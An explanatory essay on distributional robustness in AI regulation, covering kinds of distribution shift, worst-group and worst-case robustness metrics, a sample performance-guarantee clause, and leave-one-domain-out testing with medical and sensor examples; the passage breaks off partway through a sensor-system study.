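# Distributional robustness in AI regulation: robustness metrics, multi-domain testing, continuous monitoring and shift audits

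## How an AI system's performance changes after release

Distributional robustness, a term from statistics and machine learning, is the degree to which an AI system's performance holds across a stated set of conditions, including ones its developer did not test. It matters to regulation because regulators mostly judge a system before release, on data collected earlier, while people rely on it after release, when conditions may have changed. A hospital may have bought new scanners or begun to admit older patients, and fraudsters may have changed their methods. Performance can then get worse even if the system itself has not changed. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used in development and testing and the data the system processes in use. They call the shift "drift" when it develops over time after release.

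### What a test score estimates

A model, f, takes an input X (a chest scan, say, or a loan application) and returns an answer. Y is the correct answer. A loss function puts a number on how bad a given answer is. In the simplest version a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, though a developer may well count a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm. Let P be the distribution of the pairs (X, Y), that is, how often each combination of input and correct answer turns up. The model's average loss on P is then

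E_P[loss(f(X), Y)],

where E_P stands for the average over pairs that come from P. Statisticians call this quantity the risk. With the 0-or-1 loss it is simply the error rate.

Developers can't compute the risk exactly because they don't have the full distribution P. They therefore keep some data out of training and estimate the risk as the average loss on this held-out test set, as LORIA's online textbook chapter *Estimating the risk with a test sample* explains. If the test cases are independent draws from P, the estimate approaches the true risk as the number of cases grows. With 1,000 test cases and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

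That margin covers only the random error from sampling test cases from P. If the system is used on a different distribution, Q, its users care about its average loss there, E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)]. More test data from P makes the estimate of average loss on P more precise, but no amount of it can show how far that average is from the average on Q.

The usual practice of splitting one dataset at random into training and test sets makes it easy to overlook how performance may change after release. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that both parts can carry the same flaw, so a model can score well without having the competence its makers claim. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a real case in which a startup was developing a blood test for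 a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the startup used samples from university students instead. A classifier could have told the patients and students apart almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways besides the disease. Among real patients, most of those differences would have disappeared, and the classifier would have lost most of its accuracy.

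### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and answers, P(X, Y), factors as either P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y). P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is for a given input, and P(X|Y) is how likely each input is for a given answer. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct labels are the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States, so a label that is correct in one state can be wrong in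 another. Terminology varies. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift and "prior probability shift" for label shift, and many writers call concept shift "concept drift".

The categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. When symptoms leave some doubt about the diagnosis, label shift also changes P(Y|X). For example, a fever and a cough point to flu more strongly in January than in July because flu is more common then. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a change in how common an outcome is among the causes of concept drift. The term "concept shift" is clearest when kept for cases where a change in frequency does not explain the new relation. Vaccination against COVID-19 is a good candidate. *Developing medical imaging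 AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained on pre-vaccination patients to predict deaths. The model would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated, because patients with the same scan would then have a better outlook.

The type of shift determines what evidence an evaluator needs. Under covariate shift, the evaluator can reuse the old test results by weighting each case by how much more common such inputs have become, Q(X)/P(X), and recomputing the average loss. This requires a sample of new inputs but no new correct answers. It fails if the new inputs include kinds that never occurred in the old data, because the weight would have to be infinite. Under label shift, the evaluator can make a similar correction using the rates at which the model gives each answer. Under concept shift, someone has to collect new correct answers.

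Inputs alone do not show which of these situations applies. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so a previously perfect classifier is wrong every time. Dolin and colleagues point out that methods for covariate shift assume that P(Y|X) is stable, which hospitals typically cannot verify in clinical data without testing for it explicitly. Real records also combine these kinds of change. For example, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) notes that a new coding standard can alter both the inputs and the definition of the outcome. No certificate can therefore cover every kind of change, and a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which changes it covers.

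Many shifts do no harm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age alone. If the patients become somewhat younger, performance does not suffer, because the training data contained many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. If the patients become much older than any in the training data, the model has to extrapolate. If a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the patients' ages may not change, but the predictions for children will be badly wrong. An alarm that responds only to ages would go off unnecessarily in the first case and stay silent in the last. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found a similar problem with real images. It compared a tumour classifier's results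 at one site with its results on 20 batches from two others, and concluded that a shift in the inputs indicates that "something has changed" but does not reliably indicate whether accuracy will suffer.

### An unchanged test in a changed population

Label shift can seriously harm a system's performance even when the model and the typical appearance of a case stay the same. For example, suppose a test has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of the people who are ill) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of the people who are healthy), and is used on 1,000 people in each of two populations.

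| Per 1,000 people | 10% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 20 |
| Correct positives | 80 | 16 |
| False positives | 90 | 98 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 47% | 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 89.8% |

If p is the share of people who are ill, the share of positive results that are correct is 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)). Sensitivity and specificity depend only on P(X|Y), the distribution of test inputs among ill and healthy people, so they stay the same when p falls. But the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill drops from nearly one half to one in seven. Whether that is tolerable depends on what follows a positive result, since a false alarm that leads to a cheap second test does less harm than one that leads to a biopsy. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so a regulator who approved the test on its accuracy and checked nothing else afterwards would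 record an improvement.

The rate of positives does provide some information. It falls from 17% to 11.4%, and if the test's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the share of people who are ill is p = (0.114 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.02. This is the simplest form of the correction for label shift, and it is only as reliable as that assumption. The rate of positives would also be 11.4% if 10% of people were still ill but the test's sensitivity had fallen to 24%, meaning it missed about three in four ill people. Only follow-up of actual patients can show whether fewer people are ill or the test is missing more of them.

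### How the change arrives

The kinds of shift describe what changes in the data. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania point out that how and when the change happens is mostly a separate question. The answer to that question has more effect on how people might detect the change than the kind of shift does.

The change is often gradual. A traffic camera's lens wears, for example, and its pictures get a little worse each month. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody altered the models, their inputs or their decision thresholds. One of them predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within a day. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient who will need such care above one who won't, was 0.82 at validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that.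 Its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, declined sooner. Calibration is usually measured by a slope that equals 1 when the predicted risks have the right spread and drops below 1 when they are too extreme. The slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months and then to 0.71. The share of patients who needed intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so the arithmetic of the previous example probably explains little of the decline. In all four systems, the decline in calibration correlated far more closely with missing input data than with the patients' demographics. These are correlations from a single organisation, and the size of the decline may well differ elsewhere, but they suggest that the record-keeping around a model deserves as much attention as the patients.

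Performance can also change abruptly. Hospitals began to use new diagnosis codes during the coronavirus pandemic, and *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that prediction models built before the pandemic performed worse from 2020 onwards because the mix of codes and the relations between them had changed.

Moving a system to a new site causes a distribution shift from the first day. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* calls this "setting drift" and attributes it, like drift over time, to differences in patients, workflow and testing protocols. Even careful records from the old site are little help with this kind of shift.

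An AI system's own decisions can also change the data it later receives, an effect called feedback. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants catch on and all wear Oxfords, so the shoes no longer predict repayment. Feedback also distorts the records used to judge a model. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, an employer observes job performance mainly for the people it hires, so if a model does the selecting, later records contain almost nothing about good candidates it rejected. In a hospital, feedback can make a correct prediction look wrong. If a warning leads staff to treat a patient in time, the predicted crisis never comes and the record shows a false alarm.

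### Oversight before and after release

Product regulation usually follows a fixed order. The maker first gathers evidence, much of it test results. Then either an outside body approves the product for release, or the maker assesses it and declares that it meets the rules. Surveillance begins after release and includes the maker's own post-market monitoring, in which the maker collects and analyzes evidence about how the product performs in use.

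The European AI Act contains both forms of the middle step. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the maker of a high-risk system for hiring carries out its own assessment, while AI in an already regulated product goes through that product's procedure, which can involve an outside body. A substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment. But a fall in the share of patients who are ill does not modify the system, so this rule would not require a new assessment of the test in the example above. Surveillance has to catch the problem instead, and it is often limited. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a surveillance plan.

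Providers and deployers share the work of monitoring an AI system after release. Under the Act's definitions, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company that sells a sepsis score is a provider, and the hospital that runs it is a deployer. A hospital that builds a score for its own wards is both. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track drift and the organisations that adopt the product to check its safety in clinical workflow. This division makes sense because the developer knows the model, but it leaves drift tracking to the party that does not see the patients, and the paper notes that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

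Proposals for addressing distribution shift through regulation centre on four instruments, two used before release and two after. Robustness metrics measure performance in the worst group, or across a stated range of conditions, to expose systems that perform well on average but badly for some people. Multi-domain tests run the system on data from several hospitals, countries, device models or periods, and should catch one that has learned the peculiarities of a single source. Continuous monitoring tracks inputs, outputs and, when they become available, outcomes during use to detect gradual drift and sudden change. A shift audit examines a past period to establish whether the data changed, how that affected performance and why. It suits failures that went unnoticed at the time, such as that of a widely used sepsis model that outside evaluators found to perform poorly in routine care.

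## Robustness metrics alongside average accuracy in a performance guarantee

A performance guarantee is a provider's commitment that its system will perform at a stated level. The simplest guarantee covers only average accuracy on test data. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that entry standards for high-risk uses should also specify performance in the worst group and a limit on how far performance may fall under distribution shift. The details of these requirements determine whether a regulator learns anything new from the extra numbers.

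### Measures to put beside the average

Suppose a system's cases come from three groups. After release the groups' shares change, while the system's accuracy within each group stays the same.

| Group | Accuracy | Share of cases at testing | Share of cases later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 88% | 15% | 15% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 25% |
| Average accuracy | | 92.2% | 85.2% |

The average falls by seven points although accuracy has not fallen in any group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, or min over g of P(f(X) = Y | group g). Here it is 60% both before and after the change, so a regulator who had asked for it at approval would have known then about the low accuracy in group C.

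*ProME* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses the standard model behind worst-group accuracy. The population is a mixture of groups, P = Σ π_g Q_g, where π_g is the share of group g and Q_g is the distribution of cases inside it. The shares may change in use while each Q_g stays the same. Researchers often define the groups by the correct answer as well as by some other attribute, which makes the measure more useful because it then doesn't change when one answer becomes more common. The diagnostic test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity had a higher overall accuracy when the illness became rarer. If ill and healthy people are the two groups, its worst-group accuracy is 80% however common the illness is.

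The drop in performance from reference to shifted data is E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss]. When only the group shares change, it equals Σ (q_g − p_g) r_g, where p_g and q_g are the old and new shares and r_g is the error rate in group g. In the example, the share of cases in group A (5% error) falls by 20 percentage points and the share in group C (40% error) rises by the same amount, so the drop is 0.20 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.07, or seven points. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the effect depends on how far the shares move, how much the groups' risks differ, and whether the shift is towards riskier groups. A shift towards less risky groups improves average performance.

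An evaluator can estimate this kind of drop by reweighting the old test results, as under covariate shift. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) weights each test case by its group's new share divided by its old share. Here each case from C would count as five cases, and each case from A as three-quarters of one. The weights also magnify the effect of chance on the estimate. If C has only 50 test cases, those 50 now determine a quarter of the result. A system with 60% accuracy in every group would have no drop at all, so a provider that promises a limit on the drop also has to promise a minimum accuracy.

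Calibration under shift matters wherever people act on the predicted risk itself. Predictions are calibrated on Q if, among cases with a predicted risk of s, a share s have the outcome: P_Q(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s. An evaluator can sort the cases into bands of predicted risk, compare the average prediction in each band with the actual rate, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Measuring accuracy does not replace this check. The intensive-care model that Kopanitsa followed lost calibration well before its ranking of patients got much worse. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026), two models that used different features had similar and stable accuracy as the data changed over time, but their outputs diverged systematically.

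The most general measure is the worst-case loss,

sup over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)].

U is the uncertainty set, the stated set of distributions that the claim covers, and sup (supremum) is in effect the maximum. The formula comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a way of training models. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe it as a game. For any candidate model, an imaginary opponent picks the distribution in U that does the most damage, and the learner then picks the model that suffers least:

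min over f of sup over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)].

A regulator needs to know only the finished model's worst-case performance, which an evaluator can work out. The provider can train the model however it likes.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

The simplest uncertainty set contains every mixture of the named groups. The average error over a mixture can't be worse than the error in its worst group, so the worst-case error is the error in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore also the lowest average accuracy that any change in the groups' shares could produce. If that seems too strict, the provider can limit the shares the set allows. If C never exceeds 25% of cases and B never exceeds 20%, the worst permitted mix is 55% A, 20% B and 25% C, with an average accuracy of just under 85%.

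Named groups leave out people whom nobody thought to name. An alternative is to protect every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the cases. The worst-case loss is then the average loss in the worst share α, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) E_P[max(loss − η, 0)] }.

The η that gives the minimum is the cut-off between the worst share α and the rest, and the other term is the average excess over that cut-off.

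Applied carelessly, this formula adds nothing to average accuracy. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the opponent may pick any tenth of the cases. The system in the example is wrong in 7.8% of cases, so the opponent picks all of those and fills the rest of the tenth with correct answers. The worst tenth then has a 78% error rate. Any other system that is wrong in 7.8% of cases gets the same figure, whether its errors fall on one neglected group or scatter at random.

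Hu and colleagues proved a broader version of this for uncertainty sets based on f-divergences, a family of measures that compare how much weight two distributions give to the same cases. With right-or-wrong loss, the worst-case error over such a set ranks models exactly as their average error does, until it reaches 100% and no longer distinguishes between them. A regulator who already had the average error would therefore learn nothing more about how the models compare from this number.

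The solution is to make the opponent choose people by their characteristics rather than by whether the system got them wrong. In the example, the opponent might see only each person's group.

| Size of the worst subpopulation | Error rate if the opponent picks individual cases | Error rate if the opponent sees only groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 39% | 19% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
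| 5% | 100% | 40% |

Half of the people in the worst tenth are now from group C, which has a 40% error rate, and half are from group B, which has a 12% error rate. The right-hand column depends on how errors are distributed across the groups. A system with the same average but the same error rate in every group would have 7.8% in every row of that column.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) restricts the worst case further by letting only chosen features shift. The evaluator sorts the variables into those whose distribution must stay fixed (Z), those that may shift (W) and the rest (V). The data distribution factors as P(V|W,Z) P(W|Z) P(Z), and only P(W|Z) may change. The method estimates the expected loss for each combination of W and Z. At every value of Z, it then selects the same share α of cases with the highest expected loss,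 which keeps the distribution of Z fixed. When the researchers instead let all the features of a diagnostic model shift at once, the worst case was largely a change in the patients' ages, which they did not want to examine.

One study examined how a sepsis model's accuracy would change if doctors ordered a certain laboratory test more often. It used 10,000 held-out patients from Hospital A, holding demographics and disease status fixed while letting test orders vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, which had similar patients. The worst subsample of Hospital A's data with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the patients, and the model's estimated accuracy on it roughly matched its actual accuracy at Hospital B. An evaluator with patient data from only Hospital A could therefore have anticipated the result at Hospital B, but would have needed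 Hospital B's ordering rate to know which subsample to examine. The comparison also covers only one pair of hospitals, both in the same network.

The method also can't estimate performance under conditions that are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency-department records can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events happen that never happen in an emergency department. The variance of the estimate also grows with 1/α², so going from the worst half of patients to the worst twentieth increases the variance about a hundredfold.

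Evaluators can't observe the expected loss for a given kind of patient, so they have to predict it with an auxiliary model. Subbaswamy and colleagues designed their estimator to cancel the main effect of that model's errors. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) argue that the proof for this estimator is wrong and offer their own estimator.

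Li and colleagues also reverse the measure. The regulator sets an acceptable loss, and the evaluator finds the smallest share of cases, α*, at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. With a limit of 20% errors, α* in the three-group example is 17.5%, so any mix of the groups that makes up at least 17.5% of the cases has an error rate of 20% or less. A smaller α* is better. They tried the method on four models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using data from 4,788 patients. A simple linear model performed as well as the complex ones even in the worst 5% of cases, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the models' loss in those cases was as much as six times the average.

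All of these sets only reweight cases that are already in the test data. A new scanner may produce images unlike any of them. A set based on the Wasserstein distance can include such images. This distance is the least average distance over which one would have to move the cases of P to turn them into Q:

W(P, Q) = inf over all pairings of E[c(z, z′)],

where c(z, z′) is the cost of turning case z into case z′. The uncertainty set is the ball of all distributions within a radius δ of P. That is an infinite set, but Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use a known result that makes the worst case computable:

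min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + E_P[ max over z′ of (loss(z′) − λc(z, z′)) ] }.

Here λ works like a price per unit of distance. The opponent moves a case only if the extra loss is worth the price.

If the loss can change by at most L per unit of distance, the worst-case expected loss under a shift of size δ is at most E_P[loss] + Lδ. With L = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, for example, the expected loss can rise by at most 0.05. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bases its certificates on this inequality and gets L from software that verifies how sensitive the model is to its inputs. The certificates also assume covariate shift, which is not verified.

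The distance has to measure changes in the inputs, because systems can respond differently to them. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) derives the worst-case average of a yes-or-no outcome as the observed average plus the radius, up to a maximum of 1. If an evaluator instead applied this directly to right and wrong answers with a radius of 0.05, every system's error rate would rise by 5 percentage points, for example from 7.8% to 12.8%.

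*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a certificate can work for images. Before the system classifies a picture, it alters the brightness and saturation at random. The random versions of a picture and of a slightly brighter copy largely overlap, so accuracy on the two can't differ by much. For any shift within a distance ε, accuracy falls by at most min(ε/a, 1), where a is the range of the random alterations. With a = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is at most ten percentage points. The proof assumes that the correct labels stay the same, and someone has to define the distance in advance. That is manageable for brightness, but the paper leaves shifts such as weather patterns to later research.

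Ehyaei and colleagues apply newer certificates to fairness measures, such as the gap between two groups' error rates. They found that these measures vary widely between random samples of 1,000 cases. Their cost function assigns an infinite cost to changing a person's group or correct label, so every distribution in the ball has the same shares of groups and correct labels as the original data. A certificate of this kind wouldn't cover group C growing from 5% to 25%, whatever its radius.

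The radius is hard to justify. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) separates an allowance for limited data from an allowance for actual shift. More data reduces only the first allowance, and does so slowly. According to *Concave Certificates* (2026), the radius needed to cover the true distribution shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of cases and n the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. The allowance for shift is a judgement about the future that no test set can provide. For most regulated products, named groups and chosen features are probably easier to defend than a radius. A hospital can check whether its patients fit a description, but it would struggle to show that its data lie within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 of someone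 else's.

### How many cases a group needs

To estimate group C's accuracy of 60% to within three points either way, at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.03² ≈ 1,025 cases.

If group C makes up 5% of all cases, a random sample needs about 20,500 cases to include 1,025 from C. Deliberately sampling 1,025 cases from each of the three groups would take only 3,075, and the evaluator could weight the groups by their real shares to recover the average. Testing too few cases from small groups is risky because, as *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found, an evaluation on real test data can by chance badly overstate or understate performance in a subgroup.

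To guarantee a level of accuracy, a provider has to show that true accuracy lies above a limit, which takes more than an estimate. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases this requires for systems that answer only when they are confident enough. If the limit is 90% and the true accuracy of the answers is 95%, the provider needs 179 answered cases to have an 80% chance of proving that one group is above the limit. To prove it for fifty groups, with at most a 5% chance that any certificate is false, the provider needs 450 in each. The distance from the limit matters far more than the number of groups. If the true accuracy is 91%, the provider needs 13,407 cases in each of the fifty groups. A system that only just meets the standard may therefore be impossible to certify in practice.

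### A model guarantee clause

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, hold that a robustness claim has to identify the system, the behaviour promised with its pass mark, and the conditions under which the promise applies. They drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the comments led to a 44th requirement, on outside components. No one has yet measured how well the requirements work in real audits. Mukundan and colleagues would add a "Validity Case", a file that ties the evidence to a permitted use and sets out what follows if the evidence fails. A clause along these lines might read:

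> The provider guarantees that version 4.1 of the system, at the decision threshold in its instructions, answers correctly in at least 80% of cases in each of groups A, B and C, and therefore in any mix of these groups. The guarantee applies while cases in each group arise under the conditions in Annex 1 (sites, device models, definition of the outcome). An independent tester has confirmed the figure for each group at 95% confidence, using an exact binomial test on 600 cases that the tester drew at random from that group and the provider had never seen. A case that the system declines to answer counts as an error. The guarantee ends after 12 months, or sooner if the provider changes the system, the conditions in Annex 1 no longer hold, or more than 2% of cases belong to none of the groups.

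The metric is accuracy by group, the uncertainty set is every mixture of the three groups under the Annex 1 conditions, and the threshold is 80%. The system in the example would fail because of group C, although it would have passed under a guarantee of 90% average accuracy.

Suppose the provider improves the system and repeats the test. In the exact binomial test, a group passes if it has at most 103 errors in 600 cases, because a group with a true accuracy of only 80% would do that well less than 5% of the time. A group with a true accuracy of 85% passes about 94% of the time. At 82%, still above the limit, it passes only about one time in three, so the provider must either aim well above 80% or pay for a bigger test. Testing three groups doesn't require a stricter confidence level, because all three must pass, so a system with one inadequate group has at most a 5% chance of passing.

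Once the system has passed, group C can grow to 25% of cases without affecting the guarantee. If a hospital buys a scanner that is not in Annex 1, the guarantee ends and the hospital knows it. A change that nobody notices is harder to handle, such as a new variant of the disease that looks the same on a scan but progresses differently. Formally, the Annex 1 conditions may no longer hold, but no one will act on that until patients' outcomes are known. The expiry date limits how long such a failure can continue under a guarantee that appears valid. The twelve-month period is a guess at how fast conditions change and has no basis in the test.

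### Objections and replies

Developers may object that protecting the worst group lowers average accuracy, and there is evidence for this. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) simulated a population in which a small group made up 5% of the training data but 20% of the test data. Depending on the settings, robust training could improve the ranking of patients by survival in the worst group but worsen it overall. An older comparison on patient data, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), found that no special training method consistently beat ordinary training, even for the worst group.

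But the clause doesn't prescribe a training method. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), for example, improves robustness by changing the groups' proportions in the training data, without changing the algorithm. Where there is a real trade-off, it may be worth making. Suppose the provider raises accuracy in group C from 60% to 80% and accuracy in group A slips from 95% to 93%. The average falls from 92.2% to 91.6% at the original shares but rises from 85.2% to 89% at the later shares. Statistics can't settle whether it is fair for people in group A to get less accurate results if the shift never comes. A regulator worried about this can also set a floor for the average.

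The choice of groups is harder to defend. In the warfarin data, Li and colleagues found that errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone, so checking one attribute at a time can miss the people with the largest errors. A measure over all subpopulations of a given size catches such combinations, but someone still has to choose the attributes and the size. Some groups are also harder to diagnose than others. According to the 2021 comparison, the best achievable score differs between groups, which makes it unclear what "worst" should mean. A uniform floor of 80% might be easy to meet for one group and impossible for another.

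Subbaswamy and colleagues also ran qSOFA, a simple bedside score that doctors already use, on the subsamples where the sepsis model did worst, and the model still outperformed it. A regulator could set each group's threshold relative to such a baseline, so that the provider would be answerable for doing worse than current practice but not for the difficulty of the disease.

Providers can also game the metrics by merging groups. If the provider in the example merges B and C, theemerged group's accuracy is (0.15 × 88% + 0.05 × 60%) / 0.20 = 81%, which is above the floor, even though accuracy for C is still 60%. Merging can be legitimate, and Priye and colleagues developed a method for choosing which groups to merge so that certificates cover as many cases as possible. Their guarantee requires the grouping to be final before anyone draws the test sample. The regulator should also approve the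 list of groups, because a provider can hide a weak group even when it fixes the grouping in advance.

Repeated testing is a subtler way to get round the rule. A group with a true accuracy of exactly 80% has about a 4% chance of passing the test in the clause. If the provider could run ten tests on fresh samples and submit the best result, that chance would rise to more than one in three. The clause therefore requires an independent tester to run the test, and the tester should also have to register every attempt.

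## Testing on several domains before release

A provider that guarantees performance at listed sites and on listed devices needs evidence from more than one source of data. Researchers call each source, such as a hospital or a device model, a domain. In a multi-domain test, the evaluator reports performance in each domain separately. The conclusions that the results support depend on how the evaluator chose the domains and whether the developer had already used them.

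### Holding out sites, devices and periods

A random split puts cases from every hospital into both the training set and the test set, so it can't show how a model performs at an unfamiliar hospital. To test that, the developer has to keep all of one hospital's data out of training. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, trained four common types of image model to recognise tumour tissue in Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. They compared the models' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) at a reference hospital and at a held-out hospital that prepares its slides differently.

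| Model | Reference hospital | Held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.9% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| Vision Transformer | 98.3% | 73.8% |

Anyone choosing among the four by their results at the reference hospital would have seen a difference of less than one percentage point, but the gap at the held-out hospital was 21 points. According to the paper's methods section, the reference hospital had supplied no training slides either. If so, a good result at one new hospital was very weak evidence of performance at the next.

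Leave-one-domain-out testing holds out each domain in turn. With five hospitals, the developer trains five models, each on four of the hospitals, and measures each model's accuracy at the fifth. The lowest of the five figures deserves as much attention as the average. Strictly speaking, a pass is evidence about the training method rather than the released model, because the developer normally trains that model on all five hospitals and has no unfamiliar one left to test it on.

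The number of domains also limits what the evaluator can conclude, however many patients each one contributes. Suppose the five hospitals are a random sample of all hospitals, and the system meets the standard at every one. If the system were adequate at only 55% of all hospitals, it would still pass at all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that the system is adequate at 55% or more of hospitals. To raise that figure to 95%, the evaluator would have to test 59 hospitals, and the system would have to pass at every one.

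The same procedure works for devices and periods. Holding out a device model shows whether the system still performs well when the equipment changes. Training on records up to a certain date and testing on later ones shows how the system handles the changes in between, including those nobody thought to list, but not how it will handle future changes.

### What the benchmarks found

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, one of two public collections that helped make held-out domains a standard test in research. It combines seven multi-domain datasets, nine training algorithms and three ways of choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, which minimises average error, matched the best specialised methods when they implemented it carefully. They also argued that a training method is incomplete without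 a rule for choosing the final model. A regulator needs such a rule too, because a provider that trains fifty versions and submits whichever does best at the held-out hospital has used that hospital for development.

WILDS followed in 2021 with naturally occurring shifts in medical images, satellite images and text (*Rethinking GA2Ms*, 2026). Its main lesson is that accuracy on familiar data systematically overstates accuracy under shift, according to Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, 2026).

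On benchmarks of this kind, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data, a more reassuring pattern that researchers call "accuracy on the line". If it always held, a regulator could at least rank systems by their ordinary test scores.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show a limit to this finding in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched the unfamiliar data for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, and some of these subsets contained more than half of the test set. In chest X-rays, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at a second, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. The method is designed to find such patients, so the figure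 measures how much an average can hide, and a typical group of patients may fare much better.

The benchmarks may be part of the problem. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the pattern to test sets that leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to include. The benchmarks have also aged, now that many models are first trained on huge collections of web data. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) questions whether recent gains come from better methods or just from this initial training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard tests are now too easy for large models, possibly because the models have already trained on some of the test data.

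### A sensor system tested across devices, people and 34 months

Platte and colleagues designed a test that gets harder in stages. Their system uses small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field to locate people underground, where satellite navigation doesn't work. A smartphone records the field as its owner walks, and a neural network identifies the stretch of tunnel and the walking direction. In a historic German silver mine, two people with three phones recorded data for 95 such locations. The researchers measured precision, the share of reports of a given location that are correct, averaged over all locations.

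The first stage is a random split. The second holds out a phone, and the third holds out both a phone and a person. For the fourth, 34 months later, the researchers tested the unchanged models with a phone that had not been on sale when they trained them, carried by the person held out in the third stage. Across 112 model configurations that went through the first three stages, median precision fell from 0.992 in the first stage to 0.797 in the second and 0.532 in the third.

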